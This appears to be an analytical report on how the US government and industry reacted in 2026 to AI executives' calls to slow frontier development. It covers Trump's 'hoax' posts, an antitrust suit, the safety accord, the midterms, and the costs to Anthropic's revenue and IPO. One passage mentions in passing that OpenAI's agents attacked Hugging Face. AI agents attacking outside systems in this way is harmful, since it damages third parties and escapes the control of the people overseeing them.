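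China limits how much the second step can achieve. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on safety before losing the lead. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", so they would need China's cooperation for the rest. The White House wanted to keep the lead, while Amodei was proposing giving up some of it for safety work.

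The leaders of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) presents their views alongside those of executives who were less keen.

| Executive | Position in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too |
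| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right." Over the summer he had suggested that rivals review each other's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Thought the direction was right but the details needed work, and favored an industry-funded standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown, because each company already has reason to make its own models safe |
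| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed it: "we don't need any new laws" |

Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. This is better evidence of sincerity than a post on X, though a company can have several reasons to delay a share sale. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, because customers might then be in less of a hurry to buy his company's chips.

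The endorsements made it harder to treat talk of catastrophic risk as Anthropic's strategy alone, but they did not prove that the companies were acting selflessly. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Legislators were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause development and outlaw the most advanced systems.

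Some people who wanted AI regulated also distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. On this view, Amodei can be sincere and still be the wrong person to set the pace. This is a better objection than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on Amodei having hidden motives.

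Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The challenge was reasonable, but a company that slowed down alone might lose its lead to a competitor, so not slowing down wouldn't prove bad faith. The two companies did follow through on admitting evaluators, who can check whether a company has slowed down, but admitting them doesn't itself slow a company down.

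### Trump calls it a hoax

In Ireland that weekend, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Monday, September 14, he published a series of posts on Truth Social. He called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026), and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

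He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). That day, Huang took a call from Trump while being interviewed on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, and put him on speakerphone. Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that one post named Amodei and that Vance and Johnson backed the president. Vance had sounded much more worried in April, after the Mythos announcement.

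Trump's best argument was that America had a lot to lose by slowing down. He called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and thought a slowdown would squander the country's lead. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei himself accepted that unilateral restraint could be dangerous. A president who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, and losing to China quite likely, would reasonably refuse to slow down. But calling the danger a hoax goes much further than calling it unlikely, because it implies that people like Coxon and Hubinger are lying or have fallen for a lie.

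Trump also asked mockingly when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His premise that the rules would ruin these companies conflicts with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which implies that the rules would enrich Anthropic. The two men could both be right only if they had different rules in mind, or if Amodei had badly misjudged his company's interests.

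Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government's clearest attempt to stop the company from doing something dangerous was the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which officials had defended as a response to a real security threat. Trump may have worried about hackers while dismissing the idea of a robot takeover, but he had included "all other things bad" in what he called a hoax.

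The September posts are the clearest case so far of the president attacking warnings about catastrophic risk themselves. In February he had called Anthropic woke and left-wing during a contract dispute. This time he was responding to a warning about losing control of AI, and to Altman and Musk as well as Amodei. Basu thought that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it. Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. But he announced no new penalties, and fifteen days later he hosted Amodei at the White House.

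### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, even if each could lawfully have made the same choice alone. The plaintiffs must therefore show that there was an agreement. Four executives praising the same essay in one day does not necessarily show this, since each may simply have found it persuasive. But a promise to slow down if others do is closer to an agreement, and Amodei's second step depends on such promises. He acknowledged in the essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging"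 and would need government support.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without one. Both positions make sense, because a company can test its own models more carefully without permission, but it needs some legal protection to negotiate with a competitor such as Google over how fast to develop AI. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

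The lawsuit resulted from speaking publicly about catastrophic risk, since the plaintiffs treated the public statements as the offense. Private customers brought it, and there is no sign that the administration was involved, so it wasn't a political penalty. Officials could have reduced the legal risk by granting Amodei's waiver, but withholding special treatment from the company didn't amount to punishing it.

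### The memo on effective altruism

In the week after the lawsuit, a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Effective altruists try to compare charitable causes by how much good each dollar does, and many count the interests of animals and people who haven't been born yet. Some concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money, because extinction would also eliminate every future generation.

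A political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House wrote the memo. According to Axios, which obtained a copy, the adviser described effective altruism as a cultish fringe movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and whose followers put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people at the movement's foundation, noted that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, and titled a section on these ties "The Anthropic knot".

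The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei, and mentioned Bankman-Fried.

Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. But someone can reject the label and still have friends, relatives and ideas in common with people who accept it, and Anthropic's leadership does have a family connection to the movement.

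A fair version of the memo would argue, much as Krishnan did in 2025, that a small network of donors and researchers has had too much influence over what people believe about AI. That complaint isn't confined to Trump's supporters. Axios found a Democratic donor, also an investor in an AI company, who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". But tracing an idea to an unpopular movement doesn't show that it's false. The memo also doesn't explain September's events well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of what philosophers believe, and Nadella and Hassabis are unlikely to belong to a cult.

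The Axios report helps explain why Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei when Altman, Hassabis and Musk were also asking for a slowdown. Sources said the allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. People around the president thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting with Trump, and officials advised against it. One said "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. This is a small, documented loss of access, but the official attributed it to Amodei's personality.

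### Senator Moreno's letter

On October 5, Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". Moreno wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*).

He cited Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. He also noted that Amodei had told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno thought such comments spread panic without telling people how AI could defend them against the same threats. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security.

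Moreno was right that someone who thinks a product has a one-in-four chance of causing disaster needs a good explanation for selling shares in it. Amodei gives Anthropic's usual explanation, that a careful company should be among the leaders, and many people don't find it convincing. Moreno's remedy is harder to defend, because a company about to sell shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic was already warning them about the government in its prospectus. An executive who believed in a 25% risk and stopped mentioning it would be treating those investors worse.

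The letter carried no legal penalty, but it directly asked Amodei to change what he said in public, which makes it more specific pressure than Trump's posts.

### The administration's partial turn

By then the White House had started to do some of the things the hoax posts had ridiculed. On September 29, Trump met technology executives and announced a voluntary safety accord. The guests included Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Amodei, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Moreno used the new term in his letter.

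The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), skeptically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

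In the next two months Trump moved back and forth:

- On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).
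- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements are more consistent than they look. Trump came to accept that AI has dangers and that somebody should manage them, which he had denied on September 14. He didn't accept that Congress or a regulator should be able to force companies to manage them. A voluntary accord and a task force that reports to him fit his earlier claim that a strong president was the only guardrail needed.

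It's hard to tell why he changed his position. The election is an obvious possible reason, but he was still praising careful management two weeks after it. The July attack and his officials' alarm about Mythos may have mattered more. The change also can't be credited to Amodei alone, since three of Amodei's main competitors were saying similar things by September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that the accord had advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But he wanted much more than Trump was offering. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, impose speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. This also went much further than the draft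 bill Anthropic had been circulating in October. He still rejected a complete pause because he thought it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides had been spending on the midterms long before September. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave as an individual. The network favors light national rules over differing state laws. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

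In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, set up the Public First effort. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times Anthropic's gift, though Public First was also raising money from other donors.

The donation makes it harder to present Anthropic as merely a company punished for speaking up. It was also paying to influence elections, and politicians its money was used against could fairly treat it as an opponent. But the people who funded Leading the Future were doing the same, and the administration didn't accuse them of a conspiracy. OpenAI's chief executive called for a slower pace, while its president helped fund a group that fights state AI laws.

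The public was more receptive to the warnings than the White House was. AP-NORC published its October poll under the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

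The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that the pro-safety groups did well, and that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The second judgment limits how much we can learn from the first, because a group's success rate depends heavily on which candidates it picks. Suppose one group backs ten candidates who were all going to win anyway, and another backs ten in close races and wins six. The first group looks more successful, but it may not have changed any results. In a year when one party wins easily, a group that happened to support more of that party's candidates will also look shrewd.

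The results suggest that supporting AI safety did not badly hurt candidates at the polls, since well-funded opponents tried to defeat them over it and apparently failed. They don't show that warning about AI wins elections. It is harder to estimate how much opposing AI safety hurt candidates, because Republicans had many other reasons to lose. The election is also weak evidence of how voters regard warnings about catastrophic risk, because a candidate who complained about electricity bills was not endorsing Hubinger's view of human extinction.

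The new Congress takes over in January 2027. WilmerHale expects AI to top the congressional agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. That would give executives who warn of catastrophe a friendlier audience than they have had since 2023. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, but Trump would still have to sign it.

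## What the attacks cost in contracts, customers and investor disclosure

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nine months earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic lost government business and probably some private customers because of the attacks, but they clearly didn't ruin the company.

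### Government business

The best-documented loss is the Pentagon agreement of July 2025. Lin's August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it as a two-year agreement worth "up to $200 million", so the Pentagon never promised to spend the full amount. If it had spent the maximum at an even rate, about $140 million would have been left when the two sides split in February. The Pentagon gave three other AI companies agreements with the same ceiling (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*), so Anthropic also lost ground to its competitors.

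Indirect sales are harder to count. Military contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, the Pentagon has been able to keep Claude out of those products.

The ban cost Anthropic almost no immediate revenue from civilian agencies, because it had agreed to offer them Claude for $1. Companies make such offers to attract users who may pay full price later, and Anthropic lost some of that opportunity. Agencies responded differently to the ban, and Lin ruled for the government on certain claims about agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

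Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The company reported this in the fall of 2026, after the break with the Pentagon, so the figure doesn't show how much the government would have been spending by then without the break.

### Customers who hesitated

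The largest estimate of the damage comes from Anthropic. On March 10, the day after it sued, the company told Lin that its lost revenue in 2026 could reach billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Its chief financial officer had estimated a range starting in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, supported the estimate with examples, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* took from a Bloomberg report:

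- More than 100 customers had expressed concern about continuing to work with Anthropic.
- A financial services firm had halted talks over a $50 million contract.
- A pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by 10 months.
- A financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract in half and "explicitly tied" the decision to the dispute.

The last example is the strongest because the customer gave its reason. But the two examples with dollar figures total only $55 million, and $50 million of that was for an unsigned contract. For the losses to reach $1 billion, 100 worried customers would have had to cut an average of $10 million each, twice what the financial technology company cut. Losses that large were possible because Anthropic has some very large customers, but these examples don't establish them.

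Anthropic also needed to show serious harm to persuade Lin to act quickly. Five days before the hearing, Amodei (2026) had assured the public in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. He was describing the Pentagon's formal letter, which covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, while Mongan was describing how customers were behaving. A bank with no military business could keep using Claude, but its lawyers might still have preferred a supplier that the defense secretary hadn't just accused of betrayal.

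The two accounts therefore don't contradict each other. How much Anthropic stood to lose depended on whether customers followed the letter or Hegseth's much broader post. No earlier case could help estimate the loss, since Anthropic is the only American company to have publicly received this designation.

One investor told Bloomberg that some backers feared Anthropic would look hostile and anti-American (*Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*). Others supported Amodei, and several said that investors who disagreed with him were mostly keeping quiet, partly because Anthropic was the most valuable company many of them had invested in.

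Anthropic had predicted what would happen if the broad measures stayed in force, but Lin blocked them 16 days after the hearing, so nobody found out whether the estimate of billions was right. In August she still thought the danger had been real, writing in a heading that the government's actions "threaten to cripple Anthropic".

### Growth during the conflict

Anthropic kept growing very quickly. The table shows its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The October figure comes from Amodei's reply to Sacks, the figures for late 2025 and March from Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef* (2026), and the other two from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. All the figures originate with the company.

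| Date | Annualized revenue | Stage of the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering |
| Late 2025 | $9 billion | Amodei tries to repair relations in Washington |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion | The Pentagon sets its deadline |
| Early March 2026 | More than $19 billion | The formal designation arrives |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Lin has blocked the broad ban for two months |

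The March figure came out five days after Trump's order, too soon for lost customers to have much effect on it. The company's actual revenue for the first half of 2026, which Rahman gives as $16.29 billion, is more useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so it more than doubled in the first full quarter after the ban.

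This doesn't show that the attacks cost Anthropic nothing, because the right comparison is with how fast it would have grown without them. If its revenue would otherwise have reached $50 billion in May, the attacks would have been costing it $3 billion a year, even though revenue had more than tripled since February. The real cost could be far higher, or it could be negative, since the publicity may also have won Anthropic some customers.

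Anthropic could narrow this down by checking its sales records to see whether spending grew more slowly after February 27 among customers with Pentagon contracts than among similar customers without them. This comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups equally, such as damage to the brand.

The growth figures may understate how harmful the ban could have been, for two reasons. First, Lin blocked the broad version after less than a month, so the figures mostly reflect how Anthropic did under a court's protection. Second, Particle News reported that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power and that the company was securing more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. While supply was short, Anthropic could sell the computing power one departing customer would have used to another. Losing the same customer would hurt much more once the company had computing power to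 spare.

The export controls in June were a separate cost. Anthropic probably lost far less than $2.4 billion in sales, because the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The $2.4 billion is about what all of Anthropic's sales would come to over the 19 days the public went without Fable 5, at an annualized rate of $47 billion.

Growth slowed to 45% in the following quarter, which is still fast for most companies. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to OpenAI's impressive newest model, users' dislike of several Anthropic models, and Fable's problems over data retention. He may well be right, but these causes are hard to separate from the government's order. A company that lost access to Fable in June might have tried a competitor's model, liked it and stayed, and Anthropic's accounts would not show whether the order or the better product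 had caused the loss.

### The October prospectus

Anthropic gave its own account of the political danger in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26. A company going public in the US must file an S-1 to disclose its finances and material risks.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It added, without naming Trump, that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures".

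This is Anthropic's clearest statement that its public positions could provoke the government, but it doesn't separate warnings about catastrophe from lobbying for laws or support for political groups. The company was also arguing in court that officials had punished it for its speech, so telling investors that the trouble was only about contract terms would have weakened its case.

By the time of the listing, some of the harms Anthropic described had already occurred:

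| Harm in the S-1 | Had it happened? |
| --- | --- |
| Worse treatment in government contracts | Yes. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force |
| Investigations | Partly. The Federal Trade Commission had an inquiry open, but Stanciuc reports no link to Anthropic's views |
| Selective enforcement | Arguably. In June the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but it also had security concerns |
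| Visa actions against staff | No known case |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) noted that Anthropic identified no completed action of the kind its visa warning described. The government approved 219 of the company's workers for H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign staff, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. If it did restrict Anthropic's visas, it might do so for reasons other than the company's statements about AI. Rahman reported that the administration had already suspended Microsoft, Adobe and other technology companies from a program that leads to green cards.

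Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), concluded that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior". Investors therefore knew that management might provoke the government again.

### How much a risk factor proves

US securities rules require a company going public to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, where "material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely each risk is, and an unlikely event can be material if it would do enough damage. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 50% chance of losing $200 million both have an expected loss of $100 million, so a careful lawyer might list both in similar language.

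Lawyers also have good reason to list too many risks. Shareholders may sue over a danger the company left out, but they rarely have grounds to sue over one it mentioned that never occurred. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section is unusually thorough, but its length doesn't mean Anthropic is four times as risky as Meta was.

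Anthropic wrote in its S-1 prospectus, which Reuters saw, that it "may experience material revenue losses" from Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The word "may" suggests that Anthropic hadn't identified a material loss by the fall, because a company can be sued for misleading investors if it describes a loss as merely possible when it has already happened. The S-1 is weaker evidence of what will happen.

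But only a very large loss would be material to a company this size. If the cutoff were 5% of revenue, Anthropic could have lost about $800 million in the first half of 2026 without reaching it. The low end of its March estimate could have come true without contradicting the S-1.

Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its spending plans would make such a setback more dangerous. Mills noted that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and that some agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, while its customers can cut back fairly quickly. However, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according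 to Mowshowitz, which would cover a long dispute.

Many companies warn about politics in their filings. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, went public in June. Its filing called strong relationships with US agencies critical and warned that it could lose existing business and new opportunities if those relationships got worse. This is an ordinary worry for a government contractor. Anthropic, which gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, was worried that officials would use their other powers against it because of positions it had taken. One comparison can't show how unusual Anthropic's concern is among AI companies. OpenAI's filing would be the most useful comparison, but Altman has said that OpenAI won't go public in 2026.

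### What investors paid

The political attacks don't seem to have delayed Anthropic's listing. On September 14, the day Trump called the AI danger a hoax, several sources said the company was still likely to go public in 2026 (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*).

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). It had been worth about $965 billion in May. Trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

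Investors had read about the political backlash and bought the shares anyway, so they evidently didn't expect the government to destroy the company. But they may have paid less than they would have if Anthropic had friendlier relations in Washington, and nobody can tell from the share price whether they did. A 5% discount would have taken about $75 billion off Anthropic's value at the offering price, hundreds of times the maximum value of the lost Pentagon agreement.

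## Did the pressure change what executives say?

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but the attacks could still have worked if they made executives talk less about catastrophe. By October 2026 many people in Washington wanted them to. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that even officials and lawmakers who favored AI wished the companies' founders would be quiet and build their products safely. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry's leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public.

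Democrats also criticized the executives, but for different reasons. Representative Ro Khanna of California objected that chief executives like Altman were asking the world to accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. To satisfy both sides, an executive would have to sound less afraid of AI's dangers but also less willing to accept them.

Officials can punish an executive for giving a warning, and he may decide that the next one isn't worth the trouble. Punishing one company can also deter others, so the treatment of Anthropic might have influenced what executives said across the industry. Employees and investors may ask a chief executive to be careful because their own money is at stake. Officials can also reward praise with access or an appearance beside the president, which may lead an executive to drop the warnings without being threatened.

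If direct punishment worked, Anthropic would have gone quiet about catastrophic risk. If punishing Anthropic deterred other companies, their executives would have gone quiet after Sacks attacked Clark's essay in October 2025, or after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026. Rewards could have influenced executives from the start of Trump's term, before the administration had punished anyone.

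Employees probably pushed Anthropic toward more warnings, since Coxon and Hubinger wanted the public to hear about the danger. Investors had reason to want fewer before the listing. But only weeks before the company filed its prospectus, Amodei told CNN that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly.

### What six executives said

The table compares dated statements by Amodei, the executive most exposed to the attacks, with those of five others. The 2023 Senate quotations come from Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and the 2025 ones come from Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). The United Nations remarks come from Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

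| Executive | Date | Audience | Wording or position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | May 2023 | Senate subcommittee | "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" |
| Altman | May 2023 | General public | Signed the statement on extinction |
| Altman | May 2025 | Senate committee | Prior government approval of AI "would be disastrous" |
| Altman | September 2026 | UN Security Council | No level of catastrophic risk is acceptable |
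| Amodei | May 2023 | General public | Signed the statement on extinction |
| Amodei | October 2025 | Officials and investors | Defended Anthropic's policies without mentioning catastrophe |
| Amodei | January 2026 | General public | The world is "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 |
| Amodei | September 2026 | UN Security Council | AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | General public | Signed the statement on extinction |
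| Hassabis | September 2026 | General public | A slowdown is the right direction, but the details need work |
| Nadella | September 2026 | General public | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" |
| Huang | September 2026 | General public | "We don't need any new laws" |
| Musk | September 2026 | General public | "Dario is right" |

The evidence is much weaker for the last four executives. Hassabis's two statements are more than three years apart, so they can't show whether he went quiet in 2025 and then spoke up again. Nadella, Huang and Musk have only one entry each, which can't show any change. A fair test would need their speeches from 2025 and early 2026, when the pressure on Anthropic was building.

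Uneven reporting is also a problem, because an executive whom reporters rarely ask about extinction will look quieter than one who is asked every week. Lovely began collecting Big Tech leaders' views for *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* because journalists had paid more attention to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Altman's two Senate appearances

Altman was less alarming in 2023 than people now tend to remember. Senator Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". He said the technology could "go quite wrong" only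 after another witness, the AI scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had never named his worst fear.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether companies should need a license for AI tools. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," and agreed that an agency should be able to take a license away.

Two years later, Altman testified at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Cruz, who now chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be if America copied Europe by setting up a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be disastrous. Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023.

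Altman reversed himself on the most important question. He agreed with Graham about licenses in 2023 and with Cruz in opposing prior approval in 2025, but a license that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval. The contrast is a little unfair to him, because the senators' questions had also changed, and he may just have been agreeing with whoever was asking. In 2025 he also told Democrat Amy Klobuchar that risk-based regulation made sense and Democrat Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough.

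Altman's written testimony is better evidence, because no senator was steering him. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) had separate sections on safety testing, children, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) had one three-sentence paragraph on safety. In it, he mentioned "new risk areas" without saying what they were. He devoted much more space to American leadership and data centers. Both times, he argued that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

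In the 2025 document, Altman predicted that artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI that works at a human level in many fields, would arrive during Trump's term. He had not come to think that AI was weaker or further away than he once believed. Since he had also said it could go badly wrong, he had more to warn about than before.

Altman told Schatz that he had changed his position because, although some policy was good, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned "how the world works". As an example, he said OpenAI was launching new features later in Europe because of the approval process there. A commentator in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, guessed instead that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

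Altman also had a friendly relationship with Trump to protect. In early 2025 he stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, and he mentioned it in his written testimony to the senators. This does not prove that he traded a policy position for the president's support, but asking Trump's party for a licensing agency would have put that relationship at risk.

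### Did the changes come after the pressure?

Altman testified in May 2025, five months before Sacks attacked Clark and more than nine months before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so neither event can explain his reversal. He may have been adapting to Trump's orders and Vance's Paris speech, which came a few months before his testimony.

Some of the change began before the administration took office. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored two texts by each of seven technology leaders for excessive faith in technology. The score is the number of sentences that express this faith or dismiss concerns about AI, minus the number that admit a risk, propose a remedy other than technology or question technology's power. The most important kinds of sentence count double, and the score is given per 1,000 words. For example, a 2,000-word essay with six double-weight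 sentences about inevitable progress and two single-weight sentences admitting risks would score (6 × 2 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 5.

Five of the seven leaders scored higher in their later text. Altman's score rose sharply between two pieces he published in 2024, while Biden was president. In the second, he promised a future in which everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now, and he repeated this almost word for word in his 2025 Senate testimony. So at least some of the optimism in that testimony was not written for Trump's allies in the Senate.

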